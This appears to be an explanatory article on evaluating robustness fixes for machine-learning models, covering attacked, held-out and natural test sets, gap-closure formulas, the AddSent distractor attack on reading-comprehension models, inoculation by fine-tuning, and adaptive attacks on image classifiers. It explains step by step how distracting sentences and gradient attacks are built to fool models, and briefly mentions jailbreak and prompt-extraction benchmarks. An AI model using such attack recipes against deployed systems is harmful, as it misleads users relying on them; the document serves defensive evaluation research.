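# How to evaluate a robustness fix: attacked test sets, held-out attacks, in-domain checks and transfer to natural questions

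## What a robustness fix is and what a reported gain can mean

A robustness fix is a change to a machine-learning model, or to the software around it, meant to reduce the model's errors on inputs designed to cause them. These inputs are usually called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified test item that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

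Developers usually support a robustness fix with one number, a higher score on attacked inputs. That score can rise because the model now withstands attacks, or for reasons that would not help against a slightly different attack or on inputs that haven't been attacked. The attacked score alone does not show why it rose.

### Training, testing and scoring

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, the training set. A model can do well on those examples by learning peculiarities that other examples don't share, so *Datasets*, a page in Google's introductory course, tells developers to test on different examples.

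Practitioners keep a validation set and a test set separate from the training data. They use the validation set for decisions that training does not make by itself, mainly the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast the parameters change or how much attacked data goes into the training mix. A developer trains several versions, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. This is called model selection, and it also covers choosing a threshold, a layer of the network or a checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training). The developer uses the test set for one measurement at the end. Model selection that uses data from the test distribution (the population of items that the test set comes from) is called oracle selection, because it relies on data that nobody would have in practice. In real use, the inputs often come from a different population than the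 training data did, a difference called distribution shift.

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a passage, needs a finer measure because an answer can be partly right. An item from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) illustrates the scoring. In the passage, two of Nikola Tesla's uncles raise the money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the reference answer is "Prague".

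The item comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Its founding paper, *SQuAD* (2016), set two scores for it, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives credit only for a prediction identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, by a formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out:

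F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the prediction + words in the reference answer)

Suppose the reference answer is "Prague" and the model answers "the city of Prague". Scoring ignores the article, which leaves three words, one of them shared with the reference. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, while exact match is 0. The answer "Chicago" scores 0 on both. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for a test set is the average over its questions. A fix that makes a model's answers longer or shorter will therefore change F1, even if the model is no better or worse at finding answers in a passage.

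### Attacks and the main kinds of fix

If we add the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to the end of the passage, a human reader still answers Prague, but a model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question may well answer Chicago. Word overlap is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task.

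Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function that takes a passage, a question and an answer, sometimes with access to the model, and returns an altered version of all three. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the altered items. They require each altered item to stay close to the original and to be valid, meaning that a human would still judge the stated answer correct. Without validity, the model might score low only because the attack had changed the right answer.

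An attack family is a set of attacks built by the same recipe. Appending a distracting sentence is one family, even if the names and cities in the sentence change, and adding typing errors to the question is another. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular fix under test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for adaptive attacks and a stated threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do). The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

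Most fixes belong to one of four kinds:

- Adversarial training data: developers add attacked examples, with their correct answers, to the training set.
- A changed training objective: developers alter the quantity that training minimises, for instance by adding a penalty when a harmless edit to the input changes the output.
- Removal or amplification of internal features: researchers find patterns in the model's intermediate calculations that track something like word overlap, and weaken or strengthen them.
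- A detector in front of the model: a separate program screens each input and stops the ones that look like attacks.

A detector leaves the model unchanged but has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A detector that blocked every input would stop every attack, but its false-positive rate would be 100%. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so detection does not avoid the underlying difficulty.

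### Four scores, before and after

Four test sets, each scored before the fix (0) and after it (1), give eight numbers.

| Score | Test items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C, clean in-domain | Unaltered items like the training data | The Tesla passage and question as they stand |
| A, attacked | Items altered by the attack that the fix was designed against | The passage with the Chicago sentence at the end |
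| H, held-out attack family | Items altered by a family that played no part in building or tuning the fix | The original passage, with typing errors in the question |
| N, natural questions | Questions from other sources, by people who were not trying to fool a model | A question about Tesla that somebody typed into a search engine |

The change from C0 to C1 is the in-domain regression check. Reporting attacked accuracy beside clean accuracy is now standard, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, but the clean figure needs a reference point. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of what robust image classifiers lose, defines the accuracy gap as a robust model's clean accuracy minus a reference value, and warns that comparison with weak ordinary models makes the gap look small. The right reference for judging a single fix is the same model without it.

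H is valid only if the held-out attacks played no part in developing the fix. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It leaves one attack family at a time out of both training and validation, then tests on that family alone. Excluding the family only from training would not be enough, because a family used to set a threshold during validation has already influenced the fix. Deciding where one family ends and the next begins is partly a judgement, but changing only the name in a distracting sentence hardly creates a new kind of attack.

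N concerns ordinary use. Strictly, a natural question is one whose author wanted the answer, but a looser definition includes any question that wasn't written to fool a model. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that crowdworkers wrote the Stanford questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, so those questions meet only the looser definition. They also cannot be used to measure N for a model trained on them. *NewsQA*'s own questions, which are about news articles, could be used if nobody trained or tuned the fix on them. The change from N0 to N1 is natural-question transfer, and it can be positive or negative. Weakening a shortcut may help on every kind of question, or it may remove a strategy that was useful on most of them.

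### The share of the gap closed

The difference C0 − A0 is the damage the attack does to the unfixed model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests chatbots against prompts meant to get round their safety rules, calls the corresponding quantity the Resilience Gap and measures both halves on the same underlying requests, so that the difference reflects the attack and not a change of topic. A fix's gain then becomes a share of that damage:

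share of the gap closed = (A1 − A0) / (C0 − A0)

*ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that control simulated machines, uses the same formula under the name "defense recovery". Zero means no improvement, 1 means the attacked score returned to the old clean score, and a negative value means the fix lowered the attacked score. With invented scores of C0 = 80, A0 = 40 and A1 = 70, the share is 30/40, or 75%.

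The formula does not include or constrain H or N. Two models could both reach A1 = 70 after a fix, closing 75% of the gap, even if one compares the person in the question with the person in each sentence and the other skips the last sentence of every passage. These models will behave very differently when the distracting sentence is not at the end.

C1 is also missing, and some authors include it by defining closure differently. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, define closure as the proportional reduction in the gap between clean and attacked scores, or 1 − (C1 − A1) / (C0 − A0). The two formulas agree if the clean score doesn't change. If it falls, the second formula overstates the improvement. For example, if C drops from 80 to 60 while A stays at 40, the second formula gives a closure of 50%, even though the model gets no more answers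 right under attack.

The share can also exceed 1, when A1 ends above C0. A model that has become better at reading comprehension overall also gains on attacked passages. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) distinguishes a high attacked score that reflects high ordinary performance from additional robustness to the attack. When an attack lowers the score only slightly, the denominator is so small that the share means little. For example, a one-point gain on a two-point gap gives a share of 50%.

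### Four explanations of a higher attacked score

The model may have learned the attack's signature. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) names two cues that a model can learn from appended distractors during training, namely that the last sentence is unlikely to hold the real answer and that a fixed set of fake answers is never right. A model that has learned both will answer Prague without having noticed that Tadakatsu is not Tesla. Jia and Liang called this overfitting the adversary, and it became the main lesson of the work on Adversarial SQuAD, their attacked version of the Stanford questions. H exposes this overfitting. If A rises steeply and H hardly moves, the model has probably learned something about the recipe. This inference is strongest when the held-out attacks exploit the same weakness by other means. Typing errors test a different weakness,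 so a flat H on them limits how broad a robustness gain can be claimed but doesn't explain the gain in A.

A fix may also raise attacked accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Suppose training makes the model accept an answer only if its sentence repeats the question's wording, including the name and date. The model then rejects the Chicago sentence, which has the wrong name and year. It also rejects the true sentence, which describes "him" leaving Gospić and never uses the word "moved". Accuracy on C will fall as a result, and often accuracy on N too, since people who have not seen a passage are unlikely to use its phrasing. Vassilev and colleagues regard some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and want new defences judged on both at once. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the relevant hyperparameters as "tuning knobs"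 between the two.

Such an exchange may be worth making, but somebody has to state the price. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), on image classifiers, has an explicit rule for choosing settings: keep at least 90% of the original clean accuracy, and do better than the original on distorted inputs. In the notation above, C1/C0 ≥ 0.9 and A1/A0 > 1. Taken literally, the rule admits a fix that gives up a tenth of its clean accuracy for a trivial gain under attack. Whether a trade pays depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction p of inputs are attacked and all errors cost the same, the fix helps overall only when

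p × (A1 − A0) > (1 − p) × (C0 − C1)

If a fix adds 30 points of accuracy on attacked inputs and loses 4 on clean ones, it raises overall accuracy only when p, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 4/34, or about 12%. Many systems are attacked far less often than that, though a single successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

The gain may also come from choosing settings on the test data. A team that trains twenty versions, scores them all on the attacked test set and publishes the best has partly selected for luck. If all twenty were equally good and chance moved each score independently by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would be nearly 3 points too high on average. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, for example, compared five mixtures of ordinary and attacked training data on one of Jia and Liang's attacked sets, and reported the winner's score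 from that same comparison. To measure the effect, a developer can make every choice on validation data and then score the chosen version once on fresh items from the same attack, taking any drop from the validation score as the measure of luck. H and N do not protect against this unless the developer also left them unseen until the choices were final.

The model may also have become more robust. In the Tesla item, it would now track who moved and when. H should then rise on families that exploit the same confusion, C and N should hold or improve, and the gain should survive an adaptive attack. For example, an attacker who knows that the model now checks names might append a sentence about Tesla's cousin moving to Chicago in 1880. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because what matters is how well it handles attacks nobody foresaw. Surviving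 such attempts gives only provisional support. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that adaptive attacks give an upper bound on robustness, which a stronger attack can always lower.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same fix. A model may learn a little about names and a lot about last sentences, lose two points on clean passages, and gain another point from a lucky checkpoint. A reporting protocol should therefore require all eight scores and a record of which data guided each choice. If A rises by 30 points and H rises by 6 on an attack family that exploits the same weakness, about a fifth of the gain has carried over to an attack the developers did not prepare for.

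## 2017 to 2019: training on an attack and testing on the same attack

The obvious way to make a model withstand an attack is to train it on examples of that attack. Jia and Liang tried this in 2017 with AddSent, their main attack, and the model's F1 under attack doubled. When they changed two superficial details of the attack, nearly all the gain disappeared.

### How AddSent writes a distracting sentence

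One SQuAD passage is about the ages of quarterbacks in the Super Bowl. Peyton Manning holds the record at 39, and the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. AddSent has to produce a sentence that looks relevant to this question without answering it, which takes four steps:

1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. It swaps names and numbers for near neighbours in a table of word vectors, which places words with similar uses close together. Here 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV.
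2. Pick a fake answer of the right type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer for each. For a person, it is Jeff Dean.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. The output can be odd. From a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the rules produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
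4. Repair the statement. Five crowdworkers each edit it independently, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

In the Super Bowl example, the resulting sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." AddSent tries each approved version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. The model here was an ensemble version of BiDAF, a neural network for reading comprehension published in 2016. The attack changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. A weaker variant, AddOneSent, appends one approved sentence at random, without querying the model.

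On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of these models to develop the attack, so they had not simply fitted it to the models they tested. When one of those four went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Human F1 fell much less, from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent and to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Most of the difference between the two human scores arises because AddSent takes the worst of several attempts, so it also picks up people's ordinary mistakes.

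These models were built for this one task with the methods of the time, so the score of 36.4 doesn't predict how a 2026 language model would do. Researchers have since tested current models on natural edits to the same passages. The design of the early experiments still matters.

### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps on the training set, because paying crowdworkers to repair a sentence for every example would have cost too much. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples plus the attacked ones, and a second on the original examples alone as a control.

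They also built a second test, AddSentMod. It uses a different list of fake answers, with Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean, and it puts the distracting sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end.

| Test items | F1, original training data | F1, with AddSent examples added | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 | |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 87% |
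| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 12% |

On AddSent, retraining recovered 35.6 of the 41.0 points lost to the attack. On AddSentMod, it recovered 4.9 of 41.5. Neither of AddSentMod's changes makes the distractor harder to reject based on its content, since a model that distinguished the Champ Bowl from the Super Bowl would do equally well wherever the distractor appeared and whoever it named. Jia and Liang attributed the failure to the model's reliance on two cues, the distractor's position at the end and the fixed list of fake answers.

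The fix would have passed a check on clean data alone. Clean F1 fell by 0.7 points, a loss most developers would gladly accept for a gain of 35.6 points under attack. The small drop also suggests what the model learned. If it had ignored every last sentence, it would have missed every clean question whose answer was there, so it probably learned something narrower, perhaps to distrust a last sentence that closely resembles the question. Clean passages rarely end with such a sentence, so testing on them could not expose this habit.

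### AddSentDiverse

Jia and Liang changed the position and the fake answers together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018, and made attacked examples 20% of the training data. Their remedy, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage. It draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type, so no particular name marks a sentence as fake.

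| Test items | F1, SQuAD only | F1, with AddSent | F1, with AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SQuAD | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| AddSentPrepend (distractor first) | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| AddSentRandom (distractor anywhere) | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (distractor first, new fake answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Training on plain AddSent closed 88% of the gap on AddSent but 11% on AddSentMod, almost exactly what Jia and Liang had found with a weaker model. The model's main cue was the distractor's position. Moving the distractor from the end to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Training on AddSentDiverse instead nearly eliminated the differences between the attacked sets and raised the share of the gap closed on AddSentMod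 to 82%.

Further comparisons confirm that models learn regularities in the training distractors. When Wang and Bansal always put the training distractor first, the model scored 79.81 on tests with the distractor first and 60.22 on tests with it last. A model trained with the distractor always last showed the opposite pattern. When the positions were random but the fake answers came from a fixed list, using a new list at test time lowered the score by 3.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for a model trained on randomly drawn fake answers.

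Wang and Bansal also changed the model's inputs. Word vectors tend to place antonyms close together, because words like "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar sentences, so a model that relies on them can easily miss AddSent's substitutions. They gave each word in the passage two yes-or-no features, which record whether the question contains a synonym or an antonym of it, and did the same for words in the question. With AddSentDiverse training, these features raised F1 on AddSent from 76.95 to 78.91 and brought clean F1 back to 84.49, close to where it began. Without adversarial training, they added only about two points under attack. Wang and Bansal attribute this to ordinary SQuAD having too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use the features. However, the features come from WordNet, the dictionary that AddSent uses to find its antonyms, so they might help less against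 an attack that took its substitutions from elsewhere.

The test sets have a similar problem. All four insert one sentence, made by altering the question with the same rules. They differ only in the sentence's position and the fake answers, which are the two things AddSentDiverse randomises. The last three sets are a fair but easy test of transfer for the model trained on plain AddSent. For the model trained on AddSentDiverse, they are closer to more samples from the training distribution. The results show that Wang and Bansal removed two known shortcuts, but not whether the model would withstand an attack built in another way.

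Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, tested on attacks that differed from the one used in training. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on AddSentDiverse and SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Clean F1 before this training was 81.17. On passages with two distractors instead of one, the training raised F1 from 45.31 to 76.52, closing 87% of the gap to the clean score. When the attack rephrased the question instead, F1 rose from 43.67 to 45.23, closing 4% of the gap. On a milder attack, which replaced words in the answer sentence with synonyms, F1 rose from 71.97 to 77.28.

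F1 fell on one attack, from 77.75 to 70.91. In this attack, a program adds a distractor and deletes the sentence that holds the answer, so the correct response is that the passage has no answer. A model that checked whether a sentence was about the right person or event should have improved. The drop fits better with a model that had learned to choose the more plausible of two candidate sentences and was more easily misled when the one with the answer was missing.

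### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used training on an attack as a diagnostic test. A model may fail on attacked items because its training data contained nothing like them, or because that kind of model cannot learn to handle them. To find out which, they take a model trained on ordinary data and continue training it (fine-tuning) on a small dose of attacked examples, at most 1,000. They score it on ordinary and attacked test items before and after, and distinguish three outcomes:

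- Outcome 1: the attacked score rises to about the ordinary level and the ordinary score holds. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Outcome 2: neither score moves. The attack has probably found a weakness in the model itself.
- Outcome 3: the ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the attacked one. The attacked data conflict with the ordinary data in some way, for example by having a different mix of correct answers.

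Five of the six attacked datasets test natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two of the datasets add an empty phrase, "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to the end of the hypothesis. After training on 100 attacked examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, a network called ESIM closed over 90% of the accuracy gap on both datasets and kept its ordinary accuracy, which is Outcome 1. Misspellings led to Outcome 2, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual letters. Adding "and true is true" five times to the premise also led to Outcome 2, although that attack had lowered ESIM's accuracy by only 2.5%.

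The sixth dataset was Adversarial SQuAD, in its model-independent form. Fine-tuning on 400 examples let BiDAF close about 60% of the gap, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%, which is Outcome 3. Liu and colleagues suspected the familiar shortcut of ignoring the last sentence, where the distractor always appeared. The drop on ordinary SQuAD is much larger than the 0.7 points in Jia and Liang's experiment, probably because Jia and Liang mixed the attacked examples with the whole original training set. Fine-tuning on attacked examples alone includes no ordinary passages to keep the model from learning to ignore last sentences.

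These gap closures are also somewhat inflated. For each dose, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates (how far the parameters move at each training step) and reported the challenge score from the one that did best on the challenge set. This oracle selection matters more for a figure like 60% than for the contrast between a gap that closes and one that does not change.

### Three rules that pass a numerical test

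The remaining dataset tests numerical reasoning. A premise might state that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis that Tim has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples, at a substantial cost in ordinary accuracy. Nobody should expect a network to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not need to. Three rules, applied in order, are enough for most of the dataset:

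1. If neither statement contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such items.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of those phrases, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
3. Otherwise, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

Together the rules get 6,233 of 7,596 items right, or 82%, without comparing two numbers. They may also explain why the ordinary score fell, since "more than" does not generally make a hypothesis neutral.

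The extreme case is a related dataset built from antonyms, where the correct answer is always "contradiction". A model fine-tuned on it can score 100% by always giving that answer, and will then do badly on ordinary items. That result would count as Outcome 3, but it wouldn't show whether the model understands antonyms. Liu and colleagues say their method needs reasonably balanced labels.

Outcome 1 is open to a similar doubt, because a model may close the gap by learning one dataset's quirks. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this on BERT, a pretrained language model, in *Diversify Your Datasets*. After training on about 10,000 numerical examples that they had generated, BERT seemed to have mastered the task. Under the inoculation test, this would mean that its original training data had lacked such cases. They then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79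 and on 200 to 299, keeping the sentence structures the same. Accuracy on the new ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and appeared to have levelled off. The model had apparently memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. On another task, recognising that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him", BERT did well on verbs it had not seen in training, so the failure was specific to numbers, a difference that an ordinary inoculation test would have missed.

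### Later uses on questions and tables

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, directly tested the suspicion about last sentences. They inoculated ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, with 700 examples from Adversarial SQuAD, then scored it on the same dataset and on a copy with the sentences of each passage shuffled. F1 rose from 71.02 to 81.33 on the original order and from 69.05 to 73.93 on the shuffled one, so the gain on shuffled passages was a little under half as large. Clean F1 fell from 86.32 to 84.24, and F1 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, fell from 49.84 to 48.0. Inoculating with 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training gave a higher F1 on the shuffled passages (76.03) but a lower one on TriviaQA (46.9). Chen and Tanrikulu don't mention separating the examples used for inoculation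 from those used for scoring, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing particular items.

Researchers still use the weaker design of training and testing on the same attack. In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained and tested on AddSent, reported closing 94.9% of the gap, and left other attacks to future work.

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) used a form of the inference task in which the premise is a Wikipedia information box. They edited hypotheses so that the correct label flipped, for instance by changing a date. Inoculating RoBERTa with 100 edited examples raised accuracy on flipped items from 51.48% to 57.91%, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 74.88% to 67.44%. They classed this as Outcome 3 and attributed the drop to a change in the distribution of inputs. The skewed-label problem may again be a simpler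 explanation for much of it. The edited examples included no neutral ones, so the model probably stopped answering neutral as often as it should. On ordinary items that were not neutral, accuracy fell by less than a point. Skewed labels do not explain everything, since in a companion experiment with altered tables, accuracy on the other two labels fell by about six points.

Repairing one weakness can also worsen another, and testing only on the repaired weakness will miss this. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time and tested it on five. Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on changed numbers from 67.2% to 85.4% and on changed locations from 70.2% to 83.0%. But it lowered accuracy on misspelled hypotheses from 57.3% to 47.3% and on the ordinary test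 from 72.72% to 62.06%.

Training on all five kinds together, with 500 examples of each, kept ordinary accuracy at 72.62% and still brought the numerical score to 82.02%, so most of the damage was avoidable. But accuracy on misspellings and paraphrases ended slightly lower than it started, even though the training data now included both.

Training on the hardest attacks can help more than training on a varied set. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports experiments with more recent language models on math problems containing irrelevant information. Training on the most distracting examples gave the best results, even on problems unlike those in training, and consistently beat training on a mixture of difficulties.

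## 2018 to 2026: whether the attack and the scoring were strong enough

When an attack fails to change a model's answer, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences for image classifiers, and weak attacks made many of them look more robust than they were. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful were as robust as claimed.

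### Why a failed attack proves little

Attacks on image classifiers usually change many pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. A model is robust on a photograph if it labels every permitted version correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which it is robust. Nobody can check every version, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit.

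Attackers therefore search, usually with the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step based on the gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Finding a misclassified version proves that the model is not robust on that photograph, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, so a fixed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack finds misclassified versions of 40 photographs out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better search could show that it is only 5%.

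A lower bound on robustness needs a mathematical proof. Researchers can prove robustness for some networks, but only for the particular images they check. As of 2022, the robustness they could prove was lower than what the best unproved defences seemed to achieve.

Some defences also make errors harder for an attack to find without removing them. If a defence adds random noise or rounds off the input, the gradient may no longer guide the attack towards an error. This is called gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences that depended on it.

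### The 2019 guidelines

Nicholas Carlini and eight co-authors wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because other researchers were quickly refuting most papers that proposed defences. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the photograph with a different one. A developer may keep something secret even from an attacker who knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if the secret is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the model.

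The developer has to work out what attack could defeat this particular fix, and try it. Well-known attacks with their default settings aren't enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. The attack used in training isn't enough either, even if it was the strongest one available.

Carlini and colleagues also list checks that can reveal a broken attack:

- A many-step attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack.
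- Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate. With no limit on the changes, it should reach 100%.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If the success rate rises, the search had stopped too early.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that sees only the model's outputs. If it doesn't, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

They warn against treating the list as a certificate, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of it.

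Their advice on scoring applies to any task. Suppose a developer runs three attacks on the same five items:

| Item | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

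X is the strongest attack, so a developer who reports only the strongest attack's average will report 60%. But an attacker is free to use X on items 2 and 4, Y on item 3 and Z on item 5, which leaves one item in five. The two figures take the minimum at different points:

strongest single attack = the lowest, over attacks, of (the average over items)

per-example accuracy = the average, over items, of (the lowest score over attacks)

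If an item counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly under every attack, accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack. The two are equal if the strongest attack breaks every item that any other attack breaks, and Carlini and colleagues say that they are often close in practice. A large difference means that the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

Per-example scoring has a drawback for models that make random mistakes, because each additional attack gives the model another chance to make one. This happened to the human readers whom Jia and Liang tested on AddSent. A useful control is to score the model in the same way on as many harmless variations of each item as there are attacks.

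### A repair that looked almost three times as good

In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of attack matters in model repair, where developers find inputs that a model gets wrong and train it further on them. Developers often choose these inputs by neuron coverage, which favours sets of inputs that activate many of the network's units. The team repaired an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier by training it on selected images and PGD-attacked versions of them, and compared this with the same kind of training without the selection. Their strongest test was AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need no manual tuning.

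| Accuracy (%) | Before repair | Adversarial training, no selection | Adversarial training with neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| FGSM | 30.5 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| PGD | 0 | 85.0 | 68.8 |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 36.6 | 23.8 |

The model repaired with neuron coverage has a robust accuracy of 67.9% under FGSM but only 23.8% under AutoAttack. FGSM, the weak attack, also leads to the wrong choice of method, because it makes training with and without neuron coverage look equally good. Under AutoAttack, the version without neuron coverage is 12.8 points better.

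The PGD row fails the first check in the list above. After training without selection, the model gets 85.0% right under the many-step attack but only 68.9% under the one-step attack, which should be weaker. The training examples came from PGD, so the model had probably learned to make that particular search fail, much as BiDAF learned where AddSent puts its sentence.

Ghamizi and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on neural network testing, all from leading software engineering venues. None used state-of-the-art attacks or evaluation methods, although only nine set out to improve a model.

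### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. They change the defended model so that an error certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate many altered versions of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label.
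3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original and the inner versions and 1 for the versions at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image. Otherwise, every version at the limit is now an error that the attack is allowed to find.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model and record whether it finds an error.
5. Try about the same number of random changes. If random guessing does almost as well as the attack, the planted errors were too easy to find.

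An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, all of which they or others had broken with better attacks. The test would have flagged eleven of the original evaluations.

In one of them, the original attack found the planted errors only 4% of the time. The code had let part of the network keep updating during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence included a detector that was not accounted for in its original evaluation. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

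For defences with detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an error that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector can pass the ordinary test by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed the test, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random changes found more than 75% of them. A sound evaluation must therefore pass the test, but passing does not prove that an evaluation is sound. Failing shows that the evaluation is weak, but not that the defence is. In four of the thirteen cases, even the improved attack that broke the defence failed the test, which suggests that a stronger attack exists.

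### Warning signs during the attack

A cheaper approach is to watch the search while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six automatic warnings:

- The model returns no usable gradient.
- The model's error jumps around when the input barely changes.
- The attack found an error along the way but returned a later, harmless version.
- The search was still improving when it stopped.
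- The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Pintor and colleagues found an ordinary programming mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, so anyone using these libraries normally could have overestimated a model's robustness.

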